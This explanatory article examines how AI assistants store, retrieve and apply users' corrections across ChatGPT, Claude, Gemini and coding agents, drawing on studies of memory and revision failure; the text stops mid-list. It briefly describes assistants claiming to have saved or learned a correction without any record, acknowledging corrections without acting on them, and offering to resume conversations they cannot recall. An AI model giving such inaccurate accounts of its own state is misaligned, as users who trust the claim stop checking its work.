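# How AI assistants can show that they have learned from users' corrections

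## What does it mean for an assistant to have absorbed a correction?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that use a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, to answer requests in conversation. Users often send them corrections, which are messages telling the assistant that something it did or believes is wrong and what should replace it. The assistant typically thanks the user and promises to do better next time, but this doesn't show that it will. Correction retention is the degree to which a correction still changes the assistant's behaviour in later, relevant tasks without the user repeating it. A recurrence is the return of a behaviour that the user has already corrected.

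Suppose a consultant asks an assistant to draft a client report, and the draft gives prices in dollars. The consultant writes, "Prices in client reports should be in euros." The assistant apologises, converts the prices and says it will remember. A month later, the consultant opens a new conversation and asks for a report for another client. For the earlier message to have its full effect, it has to pass through seven stages.

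| Stage | What success looks like |
|---|---|
| Understanding | The assistant's reading of the message matches what the consultant meant: euros, in client reports |
| Acknowledgement | The reply accepts the correction |
| Application | Every price in the current draft changes to euros |
| Storage | A note of the rule goes somewhere that outlasts the conversation |
| Return | A month later, the note reaches the model along with the new request |
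| Compliance | The new report gives its prices in euros |
| Scope | The consultant's internal dollar budget and private shopping stay as they were |

On the day of the correction, the consultant sees only the acknowledgement and the converted table, and neither affects next month's report unless the consultant happens to attach the old report as a template. The assistant can convert the table perfectly without saving the rule, and it can save the rule without mentioning it. If it also says "I've saved that", it makes a learning claim, which is a statement that the assistant has saved or learned something, or that something has changed it. The claim is unsupported when no record or behaviour bears it out.

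Small failure rates at each step also compound. If understanding, storage, return and compliance each succeeded independently 90% of the time, a made-up but generous figure, the new report would be in euros about 66% of the time.

### The three places a correction can live

The weights are the numbers inside a model. Training sets them, and ordinary use leaves them unchanged, so they stay the same when the consultant types the rule about euros. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) calls what they hold parametric memory, a frozen and lossy compression of the training data. The company behind the assistant might later train a new model on conversations it has collected, and the correction could have some effect on that model, but the one that wrote the apology would not change.

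A correction nearly always arrives in the context, which is all the text the model is given when it writes a reply, including the conversation so far and any inserted memories. In a small user study, *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94.1% of participants said they correct chat assistants by sending a follow-up message, and 35.3% said they edit an earlier message where the product allows it. The follow-up stays in the context, so the model receives it again on every turn.

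A correction does not necessarily stay in the context for the whole conversation. The context's maximum size, called the context window, is measured in tokens (for Claude, Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at roughly 3.5 English characters). The current limit for Anthropic's flagship models is a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, but long jobs with many documents can still fill it. Many products then use compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter summary so that work can continue. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, the app holds back the user's next message, has the model summarise everything so far, substitutes the summary for the conversation, and only then passes the message on.

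The same lesson warns that compaction may drop details. An eight-word remark about currency, made early in a long session about something else, seems likely to be one of them. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives developers a way to keep recent turns word for word, but this does little for a correction made two hours ago. It also suggests a custom summarising prompt for cases where the default summary loses something that a later turn needs. So a correction can disappear from the model's context within a single conversation, while the consultant may still be able to scroll up and read it.

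Stored memory consists of notes about a user that a product keeps outside the model and inserts into later contexts. In a simple case from Anthropic's lesson, a user states a preference on Tuesday, Claude writes it down, and on Thursday the product inserts the note into a new conversation before the user's first message. Some systems insert all their notes this way. Others use retrieval, which searches the stored notes when a request arrives and inserts only those that seem most related to it. Retrieval could miss the note about currency in our example. The request "Draft the June report for the Lisbon client" doesn't mention currency, so a search by similarity may well rank notes about Lisbon higher.

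*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025), a conceptual framework for judging whether an AI system stays consistent over time, points out that a note inserted by the product is extra text in the prompt and does not update the model's internal representations. The model has to read the note and act on it each time. When the model follows the note, the result looks just like learning from the outside.

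### Where the stages come apart

Early in an invented medical exchange that Natangelo presents, an assistant suggests aspirin despite a stored note that the user has favism, an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. The user objects, citing the favism, and the assistant proposes nitrofurantoin, which carries the same kind of warning. It has dropped aspirin without applying the user's reason to the replacement. For Natangelo, handling a correction properly requires that behaviour change on the following turns and that the system record the update as a new commitment. The exchange is a teaching case and doesn't show how often this failure happens, but it illustrates how narrowly an assistant can interpret a correction that it seems to have accepted.

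Correcting an assistant in conversation also doesn't necessarily correct what it has stored. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested personal agents (assistants that carry out tasks with software tools) that had saved users' claims to their notes. Taking the claim back in conversation prevented fewer later failures than telling the agent to edit the note. Even telling the agent to edit the note had a modest effect. After two turns of these instructions, the failure rate in follow-up chats fell from 35.3% to 29.9% in one agent framework and from 36.5% to 30.9% in another, and about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes.

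Assistants described as having memory lose information at different points, depending on how they store it. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tested models on 48 artificial histories, with random codes as the answers so that the models could not guess them, and supplied the correct evidence at different points to see where accuracy recovered. When a model had compressed the history into notes, 80% of the accuracy shortfall came from what it left out or garbled while writing them. When the system kept the transcript in pieces and searched it, 81% of the shortfall came from the search. The two models were small, with seven and eight billion parameters, and larger models may well write better notes.

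An assistant can retrieve a correction and still not follow it. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how stored memories feed sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy), traced errors in three memory systems and found that 61–62% of them occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. The tasks were designed to make memories misleading or hard to choose between, so this figure shouldn't be read as a rate for everyday corrections. But *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in coding agents that users had corrected. The agents could retrieve a rule, repeat it in their plans and then not follow it. The paper calls the difference between having a past correction available and acting on it the access–compliance gap.

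*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes three stages: acquiring a preference from users' reactions, selecting the right one when making a decision, and acting on it. The simulated users, modelled on television characters, each went through 99 sessions over four months of story time. Even when the correct preference was available, the models had trouble overriding their default behaviour.

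The same experiment shows why scope, meaning the tasks and situations a correction is meant to cover, needs its own stage. Of the 56 pairings of a user with a type of preference, 18 had different settings for work and private life, so a system that learned one setting and used it everywhere would have been wrong fairly often. Memory kept in files helped the assistants choose correct settings, but it also led them to apply preferences in the wrong context. In the consultant's case, this would mean writing the private shopping list in euros.

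*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading, where managing means deciding whether to add, update, delete or keep a note. An error at any of these steps gives no obvious sign, because the saved facts look well formed and the final answer reads fluently. A report with prices in dollars looks normal, so the consultant has to notice the currency to catch the mistake.

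### What would count as evidence depends on the correction

A user who says "You got that wrong" may be correcting a fact about themselves, a way of working, or a mistake in the task at hand. Memory designers already sort information in roughly this way. *DyadMem* (2026) gives instructions for extracting memories into separate categories for what the user is like, the state of private things outside the user, and what the user has told the agent always or never to do.

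Corrections to facts about the user are the easiest to test badly. If a user corrects an assistant about a food allergy and asks "What am I allergic to?" a week later, a right answer shows only that the assistant can retrieve the fact. Natangelo's probe gives better evidence. The user mentions the allergy in session one, asks for help with meal planning in session five, and checks whether the menu avoids the allergen. If the fact has changed in between, the assistant has to use the new version.

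For working habits and style, such as the euro rule, the evidence has to come from a new piece of work that falls under the rule, with no reminder in the request. That work also has to be compared with what the assistant would do without remembering the correction. An assistant might use euros for a client in Lisbon without any memory of the rule, and in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, agents with no access to past preferences still satisfied 31.6% of them. A client in Chicago would be a better test because the assistant's default there would differ from the rule. At least one task outside the rule should also come out unchanged.

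Absorbing a correction is harder to define when the error is in a task. If the assistant leaves a row out of a total and the user points it out, the assistant can fix the total, but there may be nothing worth remembering once the report is finished. The correction is worth retaining only if it contains a lesson that applies to other tasks. Suppose the assistant missed the row because it skipped hidden rows. Getting the same total right again would prove very little, but including hidden rows unprompted in a different spreadsheet, with different numbers, would be evidence that it had learned.

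These kinds of correction don't seem to be equally hard, either. *UXBench Pro* (2026) collected replies that had failed real users and had assistants produce new ones. An automated judge rated the new reply satisfactory in 54.8% of cases involving a factual error, but in only 32.8% of complaints about length and 32.4% of those about formatting. Length and formatting made up over a third of the failures in the set, and factual errors less than 7%. These results cover only immediate repair, not the following month. They still suggest that demonstrations built on a corrected fact will make an assistant look better than it is if its users mostly complain about its habits.

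The consultant's message could be a standing rule, a fact about this client, or a complaint about this one table. The phrase "client reports" suggests a rule, but people are often less explicit. An assistant that picks the wrong reading has failed at the first stage, even if the later stages work well.

### What users believe happens to their corrections

Users often misunderstand this, though it is hard to say how many do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Liebel and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of misconceptions in WildChat, a public collection of about a million chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The chatbot had no accounts and no memory between conversations, so any user who relied on an earlier session was mistaken. A language model screened 11,429 English conversations involving Python, and the researchers reviewed 754 by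 hand and labelled 450 as showing at least one potential misconception.

Eight of those involved session memory. One user opened a new conversation by asking the chatbot to redo "the previous programming problem" with the answers rounded to dollars and cents, which is almost the same as the consultant's situation. Another wanted to carry on with code that "you and i were working on earlier", and grew frustrated when the chatbot treated the script as new. Sometimes the chatbot explained that it kept nothing from one conversation to the next. But when a user said a laptop had died in the middle of a physics discussion, the chatbot offered to continue the conversation, even though it had no record of it.

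Eight is a small number, but it is a minimum. The screening model discarded many candidates that no person looked at, and the researchers left out users who pasted in the earlier material themselves, presumably because those users knew they had to. Researchers also can't use a log to detect a belief that never affects what someone types. The catalogue that O'Brien and colleagues drew up beforehand included the expectation that a tool learns from a user's feedback, which is the belief that matters most for corrections. But in the conversations, they found only six examples in that category, all requests for the latest version of a software library.

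Interviews show more directly what users believe. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, asked 18 people in China how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. Some thought it lasted only as long as one conversation, and others thought their chats went into the model's training. A third group described something like summarising and extracting notes, which is about right, and many said they didn't know. People who thought memory ended with the conversation would start a new chat to get rid of a flawed instruction. That works if the instruction is only in the context, but if the product has saved it, it may carry over into the new chat.

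Lin treats the two extreme views, "it learns from my chats and remembers me" and "it is stateless and remembers nothing", as poles of a single misconception. The paper makes a conceptual argument and has no user data of its own, but its diagnosis fits the interviews well. Each view mistakes one place where information can be stored for the whole system. People who hold the first view have noticed stored memory and credit it to the model. A consultant with this view stops checking the currency. People who hold the second view know that the weights are fixed but forget that a product can keep notes elsewhere. A consultant with that view types the euro rule into every request and may not suspect that an old, superseded rule is still in force.

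Lin would ask where a product stores information, how long it keeps it and how it reuses it, rather than "does the model remember me?" The answers can differ within one company. Anthropic's coding tool reads its notes from files in the user's project, while its chat site keeps them in the settings.

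## Where is a correction kept, and what can the user see of it?

A correction that outlasts its conversation has to be stored outside the model. The consultant's rule about euros could be kept in an instruction in the settings, a note the product wrote, a summary the product keeps rewriting, or just the old chat. How soon the rule takes effect and whether the consultant can find it again depend on which of these holds it.

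The simplest place to keep a correction is a standing instruction, a text that the user writes and the product adds to each new conversation. ChatGPT's version is called custom instructions, which OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* (October 2026) describes as direct guidance about what the assistant should know and how it should respond. A standing instruction stays as the user wrote it, so it's easy to check. But the user has to stop work, open the settings and write the rule, and people tend to make corrections as passing remarks in the middle of a task. The main products therefore also write their own notes.

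### ChatGPT: from a list of notes to a rewritten summary

In April 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT saved memories, a list of individual notes that carry over into future chats. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation. It relied on strong cues to do so, such as an instruction beginning with "remember", according to OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*. Popular Science reported that when ChatGPT saved something, a small "Memory updated" message appeared in the chat, and the user could click on it. Someone who had just corrected ChatGPT could therefore see that it had saved something without relying on the wording of its reply.

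In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called dreaming, which goes through a user's chats and selects what to keep. Users no longer had to say "remember" for a correction to last, but they couldn't see the process save it. Dreaming ran alongside the list until June 2026, when OpenAI released a version that could work without it. Some users can still switch back to the list, which is now labeled "legacy".

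OpenAI's main reason for the change was that saved notes become outdated. If a note records that the user is in Singapore, ChatGPT may keep recommending restaurants there after the trip has ended. The new process rewrites a note about an upcoming trip as one about a past trip once the trip is over. OpenAI added, in a statement quoted by the technology site Thurrott, that saved memories could contradict one another. This matters a great deal for corrections, because a list can easily hold both an old instruction to use dollars and a newer one to use euros. The new version follows preferences more often in OpenAI's own tests (71.3%, up from 55.3%), according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

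The user can now open a memory summary, a page describing their work, interests and plans. The consultant could type a correction into a text field there, or highlight a passage and correct it. The "Don't mention this again" control makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but leaves the original source in place. OpenAI says the summary can omit details that are less relevant or that come from sources the page doesn't display individually. So if the rule about euros isn't on the page, the consultant can't tell whether ChatGPT failed to keep it or kept it without showing it.

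Some replies also have a Sources panel, which lists items that helped personalise the reply, such as a past chat or a saved memory. This is closer to what the consultant needs, because it connects something stored with a particular piece of work. If the June report is in euros and the panel lists the chat containing the correction, the correction probably contributed. The panel may not show every factor that shaped a reply, though, so a correction could have contributed even if its source isn't listed.

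It's harder to say when a correction takes effect under the new system. ChatGPT doesn't search a user's history for every reply, and OpenAI warns that updates and deletions can take time to spread but doesn't say how long. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends a saved memory for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind, since ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail of past chats.

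Removing an old rule takes more work than adding a new one. The user has to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first mentioned the rule, then look for it in the summary, other chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it. A consultant who billed in dollars for years might have dozens of chats about dollar prices, and the background process could presumably relearn the old habit from them. Deletion has also been unreliable. Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) cites tests by Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who found in July 2025 that chatbots sometimes deleted memories on request and sometimes brought deleted ones back.

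### Most saved notes begin without a request

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about 80 users under the older list system. The users were recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each had held at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT and used it actively for at least 90 days. They used their right under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, to get a copy of their data, then donated it to the study.

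ChatGPT saves memories through an internal tool named "bio", which leaves a confirmation in the exported data. The researchers searched for these confirmations and traced each one to the user message that prompted it. They found 2,050 memories from 1,058 conversations and 65 of the 80 participants.

A search of the users' messages for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget" found an explicit request for only 84 of the 2,050 memories, about 4%. ChatGPT had saved the rest without one, and 40 of the 65 people with memories had never asked for any.

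The share of notes that users didn't want is probably much lower than 96%. A correction such as "Prices in client reports should be in euros" contains none of the search terms, so the search would count a note about it as unrequested, although the consultant would probably be glad to have it. The study also started from notes that ChatGPT had saved, so it can't show how many corrections ChatGPT failed to save. In the conversations that produced at least one note, about 9% of users' messages triggered a save.

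ChatGPT's notes were mostly faithful to what users had written. When given a user's whole history, an automated judge rated 77% of the notes as direct statements or paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings arose because the judge couldn't see files that the user had uploaded. In other cases, the note claimed more than the user had said. For example, one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

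The paper's more prominent figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in users' text, is based on how many of a note's words also appear in the user's history. A note reading "prices should be in euros" would get a perfect score on that measure even if the user had asked for euros only in client reports.

The finding means that users have most of their control after a note is saved, through the notice, the list and the delete button. Columbia Journalism Review contrasted this with OpenAI's documentation on memory, which uses the phrase "You're in control" five times. The finding matters for privacy as well as corrections, since 28% of the notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it. The sample was small and mostly American and European, and the audit covers only the saved list. Users' requests probably account for even less of what ChatGPT retains now that a background process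 saves most of it.

### Claude: short files written during the chat

Claude's memory used to be a summary of the user's chats that the product updated every 24 hours. In August 2026, two months after OpenAI moved to a summary, Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* announced a replacement: a list of short files, each on one topic, which Claude adds to while the user is chatting. If the consultant mentions euros in passing, Claude can apply the rule in the next conversation, whereas before it might have had to wait for the daily update.

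The user can read, edit or delete each file in the settings, or tell Claude in a chat what to remember, change or forget. In Anthropic's example, someone corrects their company's old name in one file, and Claude uses the right name in every later conversation. This works as long as the old name isn't in a second file and the model follows the note. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* points out that saving notes before a conversation ends removes the pause when a user might have decided the exchange wasn't worth keeping. A correction that the user takes back ten minutes later may already be in a file.

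By default, Claude doesn't save sensitive topics, including health, to its memory, so it won't save a correction about a food allergy. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a notice appears the first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, and the user can turn on saving for sensitive topics from there. Once it is on, a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves something sensitive. Anthropic describes no such notice for ordinary topics, so the consultant would need to open the settings to see whether Claude had saved the rule about euros.

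A correction can also be saved where it isn't available when needed. Claude's users can group their chats into projects, each with its own memory. Notes from a project are available to chats outside projects, but not to chats in other projects. If the consultant keeps a project for each client and states the rule in the Lisbon project, Claude won't have it in the Chicago one.

In organisations that set a custom retention period for chats, Claude may delete a memory entry that hasn't been updated for longer than that period (project memory is exempt). A rule that the consultant stated once and never had to revise could be deleted this way. Entries can also be lost when a company changes its system. After moving users off the old synthesis, Anthropic let them export it until 9 September 2026, in case anything was missing. To recover a missing entry, the user had to notice that it was gone,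 paste the old text into a chat and highlight the missing part.

### Gemini: an editable page and a log of activity

Google's assistant, Gemini, has a page where users can add entries such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes". They can also ask Gemini to remember something during a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that the entry then appears on the same page, where users can edit or delete it.

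Gemini also draws on past chats and connected apps, but users can see less of what it remembers from them. Grush (2026) writes in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time* that Gemini used to offer a clean list of everything it remembered, which an activity log has largely replaced. Google tells users who want to remove something Gemini has remembered from a connected app to delete every chat containing the information and then disconnect the app. So a rule that Gemini picks up without being asked seems to have no entry that the consultant could correct. The consultant can delete the information Gemini inferred the rule from, or add an explicit entry and hope that Gemini gives it priority.

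### Coding agents keep corrections in files

Coding agents, which read and change a programmer's files, store both standing instructions and their own notes as text files. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the standing instructions go in a file named CLAUDE.md. Anthropic suggests adding a rule when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when the user repeats a correction from the last session. OpenAI's agent, Codex, uses a file named AGENTS.md, which it usually reads once per launched session, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*.

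The notes that the agents write themselves vary more from agent to agent. The table compares Claude Code and Codex with Hermes Agent, a general-purpose agent from the AI company Nous Research.

| Agent | When it writes a note | What the user can see | How the user can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | During the session | A message such as "Saved 2 memories", and the files | By editing or deleting the files |
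| Codex | In the background, after the conversation has been idle for a while | The files | Through settings; OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits |
| Hermes Agent | During the session, or in an automatic review after a turn | A "Memory updated" line, with an optional preview of the change, and the files | By editing or deleting entries, or by approving each write in advance |

Claude Code sorts its notes into four kinds, one of which covers the user's corrections and approaches the user has confirmed. Each note has its own file, and an index lists them all. Only the index loads when a session starts (up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes), and the model decides when to open the other files. The model may therefore see only one line about a correction unless it recognises that line as relevant and opens the file. The notes also stay on one machine, so a correction that a programmer makes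 on a laptop doesn't reach their desktop at work.

Codex's memories are off by default. OpenAI's *Memories* says that Codex skips short sessions and can skip a round of note-taking when the user is close to their usage limit. A correction in a five-minute session might therefore never become a note. OpenAI recommends keeping any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md or the project's documentation, and treating memories as a helpful extra.

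The wording of a prompt often determines whether an assistant saves a remark. The software company LangChain publishes the prompt for its Deep Agents. In it, the company tells the model to treat each correction as a chance to improve permanently and to look for the principle behind it. If a user interrupts an action to give feedback, the agent should update its memory before revising the action. It should not save one-off requests or small talk. One-off requests are hard to tell apart from lasting preferences, even for LangChain. In one of the prompt's examples, a user asks for a code sample in JavaScript instead, and the agent saves a lasting preference for JavaScript.

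Even when a rule is in the right file, the model only reads it as text and may not follow it. Anthropic says that Claude is not guaranteed to comply strictly with CLAUDE.md and may choose arbitrarily between conflicting instructions. For anything that must happen every time, the company recommends a hook, a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point whatever the model decides. A programmer can at least use a command in Claude Code to see which instruction files loaded at the start of the session. ChatGPT's summary page does not show what has reached the model for the current task.

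### Why a saved correction may wait for the next session

Hermes Agent shows most clearly how a note can exist without the model having it. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory* explains that the agent keeps two small files, one for its own notes and one for the user's profile, which together hold about 1,300 tokens. At the start of a session, the program copies both into the system prompt, the text that comes before the conversation in the model's context. When the agent saves a user's correction, the file on disk changes immediately, but the copy in the system prompt doesn't change until the next session.

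Editing a note partway through a conversation would add cost and delay. A model processes its context in order, and what it computes for each token depends on the tokens before it. The service running the model can save the results for the opening stretch of text and reuse them on the next turn, but if anything in that stretch changes, the saved results for everything after it can't be reused. Nous Research places the notes near the end of the system prompt, but the whole conversation still comes after them and would have to be processed again.

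The frozen copy does little harm in a short session, because the user's correction is still in the conversation and the model can follow it. It matters more when the copy contains an older rule that conflicts with the correction. Suppose the profile has a rule to use dollars and the consultant now asks for euros. The model receives both instructions for the rest of the session, and if compaction later drops the consultant's request, only the dollar rule may remain. A second session that was already running won't receive the new note either.

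On messaging apps such as Telegram, a session can last for weeks because it survives crashes and restarts of the computer. Nous Research advises users to start a new session at natural breaks, such as the end of a task. In its troubleshooting guide, it tells users whose agent promised to remember something and then forgot it to check first that the note is in the file, and then to remember that a session already running won't have it.

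Claude Code also loads its notes at the start of a session, but after compaction it rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk and puts it back into the context. An instruction given only in conversation can disappear, so a programmer who wants a correction to last through a long job can ask Claude to add it to CLAUDE.md.

This timing makes it easy to misjudge whether an assistant has kept a correction. If the consultant asks for another table in the same chat and it comes out in euros, the model may just be using the message from ten minutes ago. The consultant can test the saved note only by asking for a table in a new session.

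### A list or a summary?

The lists that preceded OpenAI's summary grow, and their entries can conflict. Grush describes an assistant that, when given a new style rule, kept the old one too and switched between them when editing. A summary can resolve such a conflict by merging the two entries, provided the process that writes it identifies which came later. The user has to trust that process, because the rewritten page doesn't show what was merged or left out.

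Some users object strongly to replacing saved memories with an automatic summary. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, Deltarune argued that a summary can't preserve exceptions and priorities as reliably as notes the user chose to save. Another person in the thread had used saved memories to hold working rules, such as how to revise drafts without rewriting them, because the space for custom instructions had filled up. This user could find and fix a wrong item in the list, but with the summary could no longer tell what information ChatGPT had and what it was inferring. A third user feared that detailed notes on inventory, pricing and clients would shrink to "the user works in jewelry".

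An OpenAI representative replied that the summary isn't meant to replace saved memories. The complaints come from a handful of people, and none posted a comparison of their notes before and after the change. But their complaint fits OpenAI's description of the summary as a high-level view, since corrections are often about details. A high-level view of a consultant's work could easily leave out an exception such as "client reports, but not internal budgets."

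OpenAI's test scores suggest the new system may well serve the average user better, including one who never opens the settings. The list seems clearly better for a user who wants to check that a particular correction is still in force, because they can look for the entry, read its wording and see whether an older one contradicts it.

Lists can lose information silently too, if an entry holds several facts. Hermes Agent used to have a "replace" action that overwrote a whole entry, and models used it to change a single phrase, which deleted the other facts in the entry. Its developer, Nous Research, replaced that action with one that changes only the specified words. The agent can also show the old and new text, or hold each change until the user approves it. If the entry has been edited since the change was proposed, the program doesn't apply the change, even if the user approves it.

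A summary could also have a record of changes. One forum user asked OpenAI for this and for a way to pin a memory so that nothing rewrites it. OpenAI offers version history for saved memories on some plans. A consultant with only the summary page could save a copy each month and compare it with the previous one, to see at least when a visible mention of euros had disappeared.

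## Does an assistant that accepts a correction revise its work?

Suppose the consultant corrects a draft and asks for a new version in the same conversation. The model receives the full correction along with the request, so it doesn't rely on anything the product has stored. The new version can still be wrong, even though this should be the easiest case.

In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant takes this to mean a board meeting and writes for executives. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a launch failed. The user needs a different memo, but the assistant only adds causes and remedies to the old draft, which still presents the failure as a learning experience and is vague about the technical details.

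### The same information in a different order

The researchers, who work at Meta, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding, plus 50 that people wrote. Each task had an ambiguous request and a message that clarified it. The open question might be the audience in a writing task, the budget in a planning task, or what a function should accept and return in a coding task.

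They gave the models the same information in different orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each final answer did what the user wanted.

| Order | Success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full request from the start | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

When the ambiguous request came first, success was 7 points lower for Pro and 10 points lower for Flash than when the clarification came first. Pro met the request's explicit constraints about 74% of the time in either order, so its lower success seems to come from answers that fit the user's purpose less well.

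Lin and colleagues explain this in terms of probability. While a request is ambiguous, an assistant should treat several readings as possible. When the user rules one out, the probability of that reading should fall to almost zero. They suggest that the models behave as if they had settled on one reading at the start and never fully dropped it. They call this early posterior collapse (in statistics, a "posterior" is a probability updated on evidence).

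Nobody can measure these probabilities in a model directly, so the researchers looked for traces of the abandoned reading in the final answer. A trace could be a phrase, an idea or a piece of structure, such as an executive tone in the postmortem memo. The judge scored each answer for these traces, which the paper calls old-hypothesis contamination. Heavy traces were rare in ordinary conversations, where the average score was 0.177 and only 1.2% of answers scored 2 or more.

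The order effect alone doesn't establish the explanation. Contamination didn't rise consistently from one order to the next in both models, and the researchers accept that general sensitivity to prompt order could account for some of the drop. A simple preference for the latest message seems a less likely cause, since it should have helped when the clarification came last.

### Acknowledging a correction and acting on it

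The researchers also compared how often the models acknowledged a clarification with how often they changed their behaviour afterwards. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the ambiguous request always came first.

| Task | Acknowledged | Revised | Final answer successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | 69.3% |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | 37.5% |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | 24.4% |

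In coding, the models acknowledged more clarifications than they acted on. Judging by the percentages, they acknowledged the clarification without revising their work in between 7% and 14% of coding conversations. In writing, they revised more often than they acknowledged, and in at least 10% of conversations they revised without acknowledging the clarification. Across all tasks, Pro acknowledged slightly more often than it revised, and Flash did the reverse.

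There is a fairly small gap between acknowledgement and revision, and an assistant that doesn't acknowledge a correction may still act on it. The gap between revision and success looks much larger. An answer counts as revised if the model's behaviour changed after the clarification, but as successful only if it satisfies the clarified request. Some of the coding tasks were probably too hard for these models in any order, so not every failure can be attributed to the clarification. Still, a consultant can't assume that a draft is right just because it has changed.

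### Why code is harder to revise

Suppose the consultant asks for a script that produces price tables, and the assistant assumes dollars. The assumption could end up in a column called "price_usd", a function that adds American sales tax, and a check that rejects any other currency. Changing the currency symbol in the output corrects what the consultant sees but leaves the column name, the tax function, and the check unchanged. In a letter, the same assumption might affect only two sentences, which the assistant can edit separately.

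Lin and colleagues give this kind of explanation for their coding results. Contamination averaged 0.256 in coding, compared with 0.141 in planning and 0.125 in writing. They warn that structural traces in code are especially hard to measure, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

If old code is the problem, an outdated instruction should do less harm when the assistant hasn't yet written anything. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested roughly this by giving coding agents five tasks from real software projects and having them read the whole history of requests before they started. Agents succeeded 78.8% of the time when the history included the final requirements once, and 81.1% of the time when it included a request for an older behaviour that was later replaced. The outdated request did no harm on average, which fits the idea that patching existing work causes much of the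 trouble.

The averages don't show how much the results varied. Of 100 runs that succeeded with the direct request, 35 had a matching run that failed with at least one of four equivalent histories. But it is hard to attribute these failures to the changed requirement, because a history that only repeated the requirements produced more of them than one that replaced the requirements, and agents' results also vary from run to run.

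### Starting again, or asking first

The Meta researchers told the models to discard their earlier assumptions after a clarification and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and measured contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. The improvement supports the idea that the models had been patching their earlier answers. Even with the instruction, nearly three quarters of the answers failed.

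It may be better to avoid a wrong draft than to correct it. Without instructions to ask, the models asked a clarifying question in only 15% of cases and committed to a wrong reading in 42.5%. When told to ask, they always did, and they never committed to a wrong reading. In another comparison, asking first still left some traces of abandoned readings in the answers, but these disappeared when the model settled the open questions and then wrote the answer from scratch. The tests were small, about 200 trials in total, and the researchers present them as checks on their explanation.

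Replacing the conversation with a summary raised success from 43.2% to 48.7% but also raised contamination from 0.177 to 0.228. When the researchers examined summaries of ambiguous conversations, 62.5% presented an open question as settled. If a consultant's conversation were compacted, the summary could likewise record the assistant's guess about the currency as a fact.

The study has other limits. Both models date from 2025, most of the tasks were artificial, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own answers as well as those of a closely related model. The user was also clarifying an ambiguous request, which is milder than telling the assistant it has made a mistake. The clarifications were always right, so a model that accepted any objection would have done well.

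### How a record of failure can encourage a repeat

A wrong answer stays in the context after the user corrects it, and may cause trouble there. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied a similar situation in agents. When a tool call fails, the agent's harness, the program that runs the model and carries out its actions, usually keeps the call in the transcript and adds the error message below it, so the model receives both.

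Gumaan tested six small open models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Some tasks took place in a simulated office with twelve tools, and others involved repairing short Python programs. For each task, Gumaan compared how likely the model was to write a particular wrong call before and after the transcript recorded that the call had failed. Recording the failure made every model more likely to write that call.

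In the office tasks, the failed call's share of the probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan also found that if the models always chose the most probable next token, they would reproduce the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

The paper's main measure is in nats, the units for changes in the natural logarithm of a probability. An increase of one nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. The log-probability of a call is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Recording the failure raised this sum by 17.38 nats on average, or roughly one nat per token. That multiplies the probability of the whole call by about 35 million, which is possible only because any exact string of that length starts out extremely unlikely.

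There are two obvious explanations. The models might have misunderstood the error message, or they might have been copying text that was in front of them. To separate these, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral one that said only that the system had recorded the call. The total change then splits into two parts:

- **Copying** = log P(call, given the call and a neutral message) − log P(call, given neither)
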